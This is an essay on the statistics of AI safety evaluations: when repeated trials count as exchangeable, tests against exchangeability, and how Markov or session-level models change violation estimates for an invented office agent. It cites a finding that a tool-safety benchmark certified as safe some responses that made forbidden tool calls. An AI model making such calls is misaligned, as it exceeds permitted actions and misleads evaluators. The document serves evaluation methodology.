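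The reply refutes the claim that every judgement of exchangeability requires prior knowledge of objective independence. But Gillies is right that ignorance is a poor basis for the judgement, and that an evaluator should find out how the trials are produced. The two sides disagree about whether such information also reveals objective probabilities. According to the summary *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), Gillies concludes that objective probabilities seem to exist, whereas de Finetti considered them an illusion. Ramsey accepted both objective and subjective probabilities.

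The game also shows why good individual forecasts do not guarantee a stable rate. Someone who can see the counter knows the exact probability of blue on every go: 1 if the counter is at 1 or above, 0 if it is at −2 or below, and 1/2 otherwise. These forecasts are correct, but the share of blue goes does not converge. In the preprint *One Probability, Two Roles*, Lu (2026) proves that such cases exist and distinguishes coherent forecasts from claims about long-run frequency. A frequency claim needs an additional assumption about what counts as a repetition and what stays the same across repetitions.

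### Betting against exchangeability

Frequentists ask whether any exchangeable process could plausibly have produced the record. One method is the permutation test. Vovk (2023), in *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives*, proposes another, which measures the evidence against exchangeability by an e-value. An e-value can be understood as the payoff of a £1 bet whose expected payoff is at most £1 under every exchangeable process, so a large payoff is evidence against all such processes.

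We can construct such a bet from the Markov chain in the table. The payoff is the chain's probability for the observed record, multiplied by the number of ways to reorder that record. Under exchangeability, all orderings with the same number of violations are equally probable, so the expected payoff given that number is the chain's total probability for it, which can't exceed 1. For the alternating record, the bet pays 184,756/220, or about £840.

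This test requires the whole record at once, but an evaluator may prefer to watch the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Sequential tests allow this by tracking the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each result at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality, stated in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), implies that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches £b is at most 1/b. The evaluator can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level as soon as the wealth reaches £20, without fixing the number of trials in advance.

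This method fails for exchangeability if the gambler sees and bets on every result. Suppose the next bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by u after a violation and by v after a clean trial. Independent trials with any rate θ are exchangeable, so the bet must be fair for every θ:

θu + (1 − θ)v = 1.

Setting θ = 1 gives u = 1, and setting θ = 0 gives v = 1, so the gambler's wealth can never change. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that allowing unfavourable bets doesn't help, because the gambler's wealth can then only stay the same or fall.

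One of several ways around this problem is to bet on pairs of trials, as in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023). Suppose the gambler learns that exactly one of two trials was a violation, but not which one. Under exchangeability, the two orders are equally probable, so a fair bet on the order doubles the stake or loses it. The alternating record consists of ten pairs, all with the violation first. A gambler who watched the first pair and then staked everything on the same order in each of the other nine would turn £1 into £512.

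Another way to test exchangeability is to bet on ranks. The evaluator gives each trial a numerical score, such as the length of the model's answer, and ranks the newest score among all scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the trials are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. If answers are getting longer, high ranks become more common, and a gambler who bets on them makes money. The gambler's wealth is called a conformal test martingale. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that the method works because the gambler sees only these ranks, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

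A third way is to divide, after each trial, the probability that the Markov chain gives the whole record so far by the highest probability that any fixed violation rate gives it. Ville's limit also holds for this ratio. For the alternating sequence, the ratio passes 20 at the 11th trial and 100 at the 14th, and it reaches about 4,770 at the 20th. The final ratio is higher than the £840 from the earlier bet because this test covers only infinite exchangeable sequences. No fixed rate gives the alternating record a probability above 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, whereas a finite exchangeable sequence can give it 1 in 184,756.

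*Testing exchangeability* proves that its sequential tests will eventually detect Markov dependence. A subjectivist can use such results too, since the ratio of the record's probabilities under two structures updates a prior that mixes them. In the example, the record is about 17,600 times more probable under the Markov chain than under exchangeable trials with a uniform prior. The tests give weaker evidence because they must account for every exchangeable process, not only the one with a uniform prior.

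### What the tests miss

Safety tests often produce records that can provide little or no evidence against exchangeability. Three hundred clean trials look the same in any order, so a permutation test can't detect a departure from exchangeability. A single violation in 300 trials could have come at any of 300 positions, all equally probable under exchangeability. Even if it came exactly where the evaluator had predicted, the p-value would be no lower than 1 in 300.

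With more violations, the order can provide strong evidence. If 200 trials contain 6 violations, the probability under exchangeability that all 6 fall in the last ten trials is about 1 in 390 million. But the evaluator must choose the pattern to test before seeing the results. Someone who would have been equally impressed by any of 200 orderings of the 20 outcomes should report a probability of 200/184,756, or about 1 in 900, instead of 1 in 92,000.

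The choice of score creates other gaps. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that no conformal test martingale can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its scores the same. For example, suppose the score only records whether a violation occurred, and an update makes violations much more harmful but leaves their rate at 1 per cent. The distribution of scores stays the same, so the test can't detect the change, but an evaluator who scored severity might.

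If a system learns during use and also produces the scores, the scores can drift because the system has changed, even if the incoming requests are exchangeable. An alarm triggered by that drift doesn't show whether the requests or the system changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful the assumption of exchangeability is for such systems.

No test on a single system can check the mixing distribution μ either. Lu notes that one infinite series of trials has one limiting frequency, θ, which is a single observation from μ. An evaluator who tested the system forever would learn θ but not whether μ had been a reasonable prior.

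### Physical grounds for a frozen model

An evaluator can reset a frozen model before every trial and change only the random seed, so that the seed determines the outcome. If the seeds for trials 3 and 17 had been swapped, their outcomes would have been swapped too, and a good random-number generator makes both arrangements equally probable. Anyone who accepts these facts and doesn't know what the seeds will produce has strong reason to judge the trials exchangeable, whatever they believe about the model.

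This also meets the practical part of Gillies's objection. The evaluator knows how the trials are produced and can check the most likely sources of dependence, such as a context that was not cleared. Gillies could call this knowledge of objective independence, and de Finetti could call it information that supports a judgement, but the evaluator would run the same checks in either case.

The judgement still depends on what the person knows. Suppose a colleague has already run the same seeds on an identical copy and knows that trial 17 will be a violation and trial 3 will not. For the colleague, the trials are not exchangeable, although the model, the seeds and the procedure are the same.

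Randomising the order of prompts gives a different kind of support. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 requests in English and then 100 in Swahili, and the provider updates the model halfway through. A difference between the two halves could come from the language or the update. If the evaluator randomises the order, each version of the model gets a similar mix of languages, so the effect of the update is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of language. This works even for changes the evaluator doesn't know about.

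The trials are not exchangeable for someone who knows about the update between the two halves, because that person expects the halves to have different violation rates. Shuffling the finished results would make them exchangeable. Vovk notes that this is easy to do, but warns that the shuffled results may still be far from independent. Shuffling would also destroy the evidence of the update, so the evaluator should keep the original order and test it.

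Random selection supports conclusions about prompts that the evaluator did not run, provided they were in the pool. For example, if 1 prompt in 100 always produces a violation, as with the trigger model, 300 randomly drawn prompts will include at least one such prompt about 95 per cent of the time. This calculation relies only on the random draw, which makes every set of 300 prompts equally probable. The prompts don't have to resemble one another, and the model doesn't have to behave consistently across them.

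The random draw gives no reason to treat prompts outside the pool as exchangeable with those in it. If the pool contained only English prompts, the evaluator has excellent grounds for judging the English trials exchangeable, but the draw doesn't support treating a Swahili prompt as another trial in the same series. Resets and fresh seeds also don't show how the model will behave with a customer's own instructions, with new tools or after an update. Extending the series to any of these cases takes a further judgement, as does extending it from a run of clean tests to the first deployment trial.

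## How should an evaluator choose, and how much does the choice change the answer?

The right structure depends mainly on how the trials work, which an evaluator can find out before seeing any outcomes. The choice of structure can matter more than the number of trials. In the invented record of 200 tasks below, the probability that a new session contains a violation is 0.42 under full exchangeability and 0.14 if each session counts as one trial. The probability that a violation is immediately followed by another is 0.05 if the evaluator ignores order and 0.82 if the evaluator takes it into account.

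### Four questions

The choice depends on what the evaluator resets between trials. If every trial starts with the same weights, an empty context and a restored environment, full exchangeability is the natural starting point. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) comes close to this by running each trial as a separate process in a fresh temporary workspace, although that doesn't reset websites or accounts outside the workspace. If the evaluator resets the agent only between sessions, it is safer to treat each session as one trial. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that each step of an agent's work affects the next, so an early variation can spread and change the final outcome.

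When trials differ in prompt, language, tools or model version, the evaluator should assume partial exchangeability, with one rate for each group and a joint prior that describes how similar the groups are. That prior can be quite detailed. Kher and colleagues, for instance, mention that a model could share information between prompts with similar meanings.

An evaluator can start by asking what could carry over from one trial to the next. Salako and Zhao list several reasons why software failures cluster. A failure may corrupt the program's internal state. Inputs that cause failures may also lie close together, so an environment that drifts among them stays there for a while. In both cases the last outcome helps predict the next, which points to Markov exchangeability. They also mention environments that become steadily more stressful. In that case the stage of the test matters as well as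 the last outcome, so the evaluator should group trials by stage.

The choice depends on which future trials the prediction is about. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and says the two need different calculations. For an agent, the prediction might concern the next task in a running session, a fresh session, a longer session or a new customer. A forecast for the next task needs the transitions between outcomes, whereas a forecast for a fresh session of the same length needs only a count of affected sessions. A forecast for new customers needs a hierarchical model and results from several customers.

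The answers often support more than one structure. For example, an evaluator may judge each customer's sessions to be exchangeable and the tasks within each session to be Markov exchangeable.

### One record, three analyses

Suppose an office agent works through 20 sessions of 10 tasks each. The evaluator restores the agent's starting state after each session but not after each task. Eighteen sessions have no violations. The other two have the records 0001111100 and 0000011111, where 1 marks a violation. That makes 10 violations in 200 tasks. All the priors below are uniform.

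If all 200 tasks are exchangeable, only the total matters. The next task has a violation probability of 11/202, or about 0.05, whatever happened in the task before it. To find the probability that a fresh session is clean, we multiply the probabilities of ten clean tasks, updating after each one:

191/202 × 192/203 × … × 200/211 ≈ 0.58.

The probability that the session contains at least one violation is therefore 0.42.

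Under Markov exchangeability within sessions, the evaluator counts transitions, nine per session and 180 in total. Because of the reset, the step from the last task of one session to the first task of the next doesn't count as a transition.

| Previous task | Next task clean | Next task a violation | Probability that the next task is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 169 | 2 | 3/173, or 0.017 |
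| Violation | 1 | 8 | 9/11, or 0.82 |

The first task of a session has no previous task, so it gets its own rate. All 20 first tasks were clean, which gives the next one a probability of 21/22 of being clean too. A fresh session then needs nine transitions from clean to clean:

21/22 × (170/173 × 171/174 × … × 178/181) ≈ 0.955 × 0.857 ≈ 0.82.

That leaves a probability of 0.18 that the session contains a violation.

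If the session is the trial, the 200 tasks amount to only 20 trials. Two of the 20 sessions were affected, so Laplace's rule gives 3/22, or 0.14. This estimate is still rough, since under the Beta(3, 19) posterior the share of affected sessions lies between 0.03 and 0.30 with probability 95 per cent.

| Structure | Violation in a fresh session of 10 tasks | Violation in a fresh session of 50 tasks | Violation straight after another |
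|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks exchangeable | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Markov exchangeable within sessions | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Session as the trial | 0.14 | no prediction | no prediction |

The column for 50 tasks is based on the untested assumption that the agent's rates stay the same after the tenth task. An evaluator who scores whole sessions doesn't need this assumption, but can't say anything about sessions longer than the ones scored.

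Full exchangeability gives a much higher figure for a fresh session because it ignores the clustering. If the 10 violations had fallen at random among the 200 tasks, they would have affected about 8 sessions on average instead of 2. The same assumption makes the evaluator far too optimistic once a violation has occurred. An operator who relied on the 0.05 figure might let a session continue when the agent is about to commit four more violations.

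### Six billion to one

A Bayes factor compares two structures by dividing the probability of the data under one by its probability under the other. With a uniform prior on the violation rate, a particular sequence of *n* outcomes with *s* violations has probability 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, s)].

1. The Markov structure treats the 171 outcomes after clean tasks, 2 of them violations, separately from the 9 outcomes after violations, 8 of them violations. Their probabilities are 1/(172 × 14,535) and 1/(10 × 9), and the product is about 1 in 225 million.
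2. Full exchangeability treats the same outcomes as one record of 180 with 10 violations. Its probability is 1/[181 × C(180, 10)], or about 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁸.
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 6 billion in favour of the Markov structure.

Including the 20 first tasks lowers the factor to just under 1 billion, because the Markov structure then has a third unknown rate. Either factor is large enough to outweigh almost any reasonable preference for full exchangeability.

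### Do violations persist, or are some sessions worse?

A large Bayes factor shows that the Markov structure predicted the record better than one particular rival, not that one violation causes the next. Economists have the same problem with work histories. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) asks why women who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. Working may change their later choices, or the women may differ in lasting ways that the data don't include. He found that estimates that handled such differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past employment.

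Heckman illustrates the possibilities with people who each draw balls from their own urn, where drawing a red ball stands for the event. The urns may have different but fixed contents, as when some sessions are worse than others from start to finish. Drawing a red ball may add more red balls to the urn, as when one violation makes the next more likely. Or the contents may change at random regardless of what the person draws, as when a fault in a shared server comes and goes during a session.

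A useful rival to the Markov structure is a model in which some sessions are worse than others. Suppose an unknown share of sessions is bad, each task in a bad session independently produces a violation at the same unknown rate, and the other sessions are always clean. With uniform priors on the share and the rate, this model gives the 200 outcomes a joint probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The Markov structure gives them 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the evidence favours it by only about 3 to 1.

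That ratio would have been about 49 to 1 if the evaluator had given the first task of a session the same rate as a task that follows a clean one. The order of violations within the two affected sessions supports persistence. If five of ten tasks are violations and the rate is constant, all 252 possible orders are equally likely, and the five violations are consecutive in only 6 of them. But the Markov structure has more unknown rates, and spreading the prior evenly over them makes any particular record less probable. With only two affected sessions, such details of the priors largely determine the strength of the evidence.

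More sessions of the same kind would eventually show whether bad sessions have a constant rate, but not whether one violation causes the next or a temporary fault causes both. Suppose the agent violates on every task while the fault lasts and on no other task, and the fault starts and stops with the same probabilities as the runs of violations in the Markov structure. Every possible record then has the same probability under both explanations. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) likewise notes that, for repeated choices, rejecting exchangeability does not by itself distinguish an effect of past choices from correlated disturbances or from people who change over time.

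The ambiguity exists even when order doesn't matter. Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and after each draw we return the ball with another of the same colour. The probability of red on the next draw follows Laplace's rule. These draws influence each other, but they have exactly the same probabilities as independent trials with an unknown rate and a uniform prior on that rate.

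### Trials that would tell

To find out whether one violation causes the next, the evaluator has to change the history and hold everything else fixed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with arithmetic errors in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running sum over many turns. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy on the 100th turn.

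Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Whether order matters for a model may therefore depend on whether it reasons before answering.

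The effect may also depend on the task, and arithmetic slips are not violations of a safety rule. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add 1 to a written counter at each step kept it accurate where the running sum had failed. An evaluator should therefore run the experiment on the behaviour in question.

For the office agent, the evaluator could save the state of the first affected session just after task 4, where the violations began. The evaluator would run twenty copies from that state unchanged. In another twenty, the evaluator would first replace the violation with a clean answer and undo its effects on files and notes. The table shows how many violations to expect on task 5, using the rates estimated from the original record.

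| Explanation | 20 copies with the violation left in | 20 copies with the violation removed |
|---|---|---|
| The violation makes the next one likely | 16 | 0 |
| The whole session is worse | 10 | 10 |
| A separate fault began before task 4 and is still present | 16 | 16 |

Forty runs of a single task would separate the first explanation from the other two far better than hundreds of new sessions, most of which would be clean. Rerunning the affected session from its start would help distinguish the other two. If the whole session is worse, about half of tasks 1 to 3 should now be violations, whereas a fault that arrived later would not affect them. The evaluator also has to check that the copies preserve the fault. If it was in an outside server that has since recovered, both groups would be clean and the evaluator would learn little about the original session.

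### Averaging over structures

Until someone runs such trials, the evaluator can keep several structures and average their predictions:

P(next outcome | record) = Σ P(structure | record) × P(next outcome | record, structure).

For networks of related variables, Friedman and Koller (2000), in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, recommend calculating a feature's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the structures that contain it. They do this rather than use only the most probable structure because, with modest amounts of data, many structures may keep a substantial probability. In an example from *Advances in Bayesian Modeling* (2025), a second-order Markov model has a posterior probability of 0.738 among five candidates. The later analysis uses only that model, which leaves out alternatives with a combined probability of about 0.26.

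Suppose the evaluator of the office agent gives a prior probability of one third to each of three structures.

| Structure | Probability of all 200 outcomes | Probability of the structure afterwards | Violation in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks exchangeable | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.42 |
| Markov exchangeable within sessions | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Some sessions worse | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.24 | 0.14 |

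The average for a fresh session is 0.76 × 0.18 + 0.24 × 0.14, or about 0.17. Treating the session as the trial has no row of its own because it is a coarser description of the same data, not an alternative to the others. Like the Markov structure and worse sessions, it assumes that whole sessions are exchangeable.

The weights change during a new session. If the first task has a violation, the weight on worse sessions rises from 0.24 to 0.32, because violations on first tasks are more likely if some sessions are bad from the start. The probability of a violation on the second task is then 0.82 under the Markov structure and 0.52 under worse sessions, which gives a weighted average of about 0.72.

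Some answers are much less sensitive to these choices than others. If the first task has the same violation rate as tasks that follow clean ones, the Markov structure's posterior probability rises to 0.98, but the average for a fresh session only moves from 0.17 to 0.14. Someone deciding whether to start another session therefore doesn't need to know whether one violation makes the next more likely or some sessions are worse throughout. Under either explanation, the probability of another violation after the first is about one half or more, which is probably enough for an operator to stop the session. The explanation matters most to the developer, who has to decide whether to clear the agent's history after each violation or look for what the bad sessions have in common.

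Averaging accounts only for the structures the evaluator has listed. Salako and Zhao follow the statistician David Draper's proposal that someone who doubts an assumption should move to a wider model that includes the original as a special case. Their Markov model includes independent trials as one such case, and an assessor who doubts the Markov model can widen it again. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it makes sense to report the prediction from every credible structure next to the average, since an average of 0.17 could come from structures that predict 0.01 and 0.33.

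### What to report

A reader who knows only that the office agent committed 10 violations in 200 tasks can repeat only the analysis that assumes full exchangeability. The transition counts would allow the Markov analysis. A list of all the outcomes in order, with session boundaries marked, would allow all the analyses, and it is only 200 digits long.

A single summary figure can't replace that list. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike results from the same group are. The correlation is a useful sign that trials are not independent, but shuffling the tasks within each session would leave it unchanged, so it can't show whether violations come in runs.

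An evaluator should also report runs that produced no score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that showed the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Suppose three more sessions of the office agent had crashed and the evaluator had left them out. The probability of a violation in a fresh session would be 3/25 (0.12) if all three would have been clean, and 6/25 (0.24) if all three would have contained a violation. If violations tend to cause crashes, the higher figure is closer to the truth.

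Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the full record of each run and the rule used to score it. They reanalysed published records to show what this makes possible. In GAP, a tool-safety test, 20.6 per cent of the responses certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls. In other benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule moved results by up to 20.9 percentage points. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points to another problem with grading, that the correct answer may change over time.

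The table lists what someone would need to reanalyse repeated trials under a different structure.

| What to record | Why a later analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Every outcome in order, with its time and session | To count totals, transitions or affected sessions |
| The starting state, and exactly what each reset restored | To judge which trials could affect one another |
| The context before each model call, with changes to memory and files | To find out what carried over, and to rerun a session from the middle |
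| The model requested and the model that the provider reported | To separate trials from before and after an update |
| How the evaluator chose the prompts or tasks | To judge which future trials resemble them |
| Crashed, skipped and ungraded runs, with the reasons | To check how much the missing results could change the estimate |
| Raw outputs and the version of the grader | To score the same runs again |
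| The priors and structures considered, and when the evaluator chose them | To repeat the calculation with other assumptions |

Tools already collect much of this. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* logs the context, memory and file changes, and it saves both model names because a requested name may not always refer to the same model. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends an identifier for each run that links its prompt, output, score and configuration. It also reports that two systems failed on the same 28 prompts, and because the record was incomplete, nobody could tell whether the tasks were too hard or the systems had lacked something they needed.

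Some records contain private data or dangerous instructions that the evaluator can't publish. Masters and colleagues suggest stating which fields are missing and why. The evaluator can usually still release the scores with their order, session numbers and model versions, which is enough to repeat every calculation on the office agent's 200 tasks.
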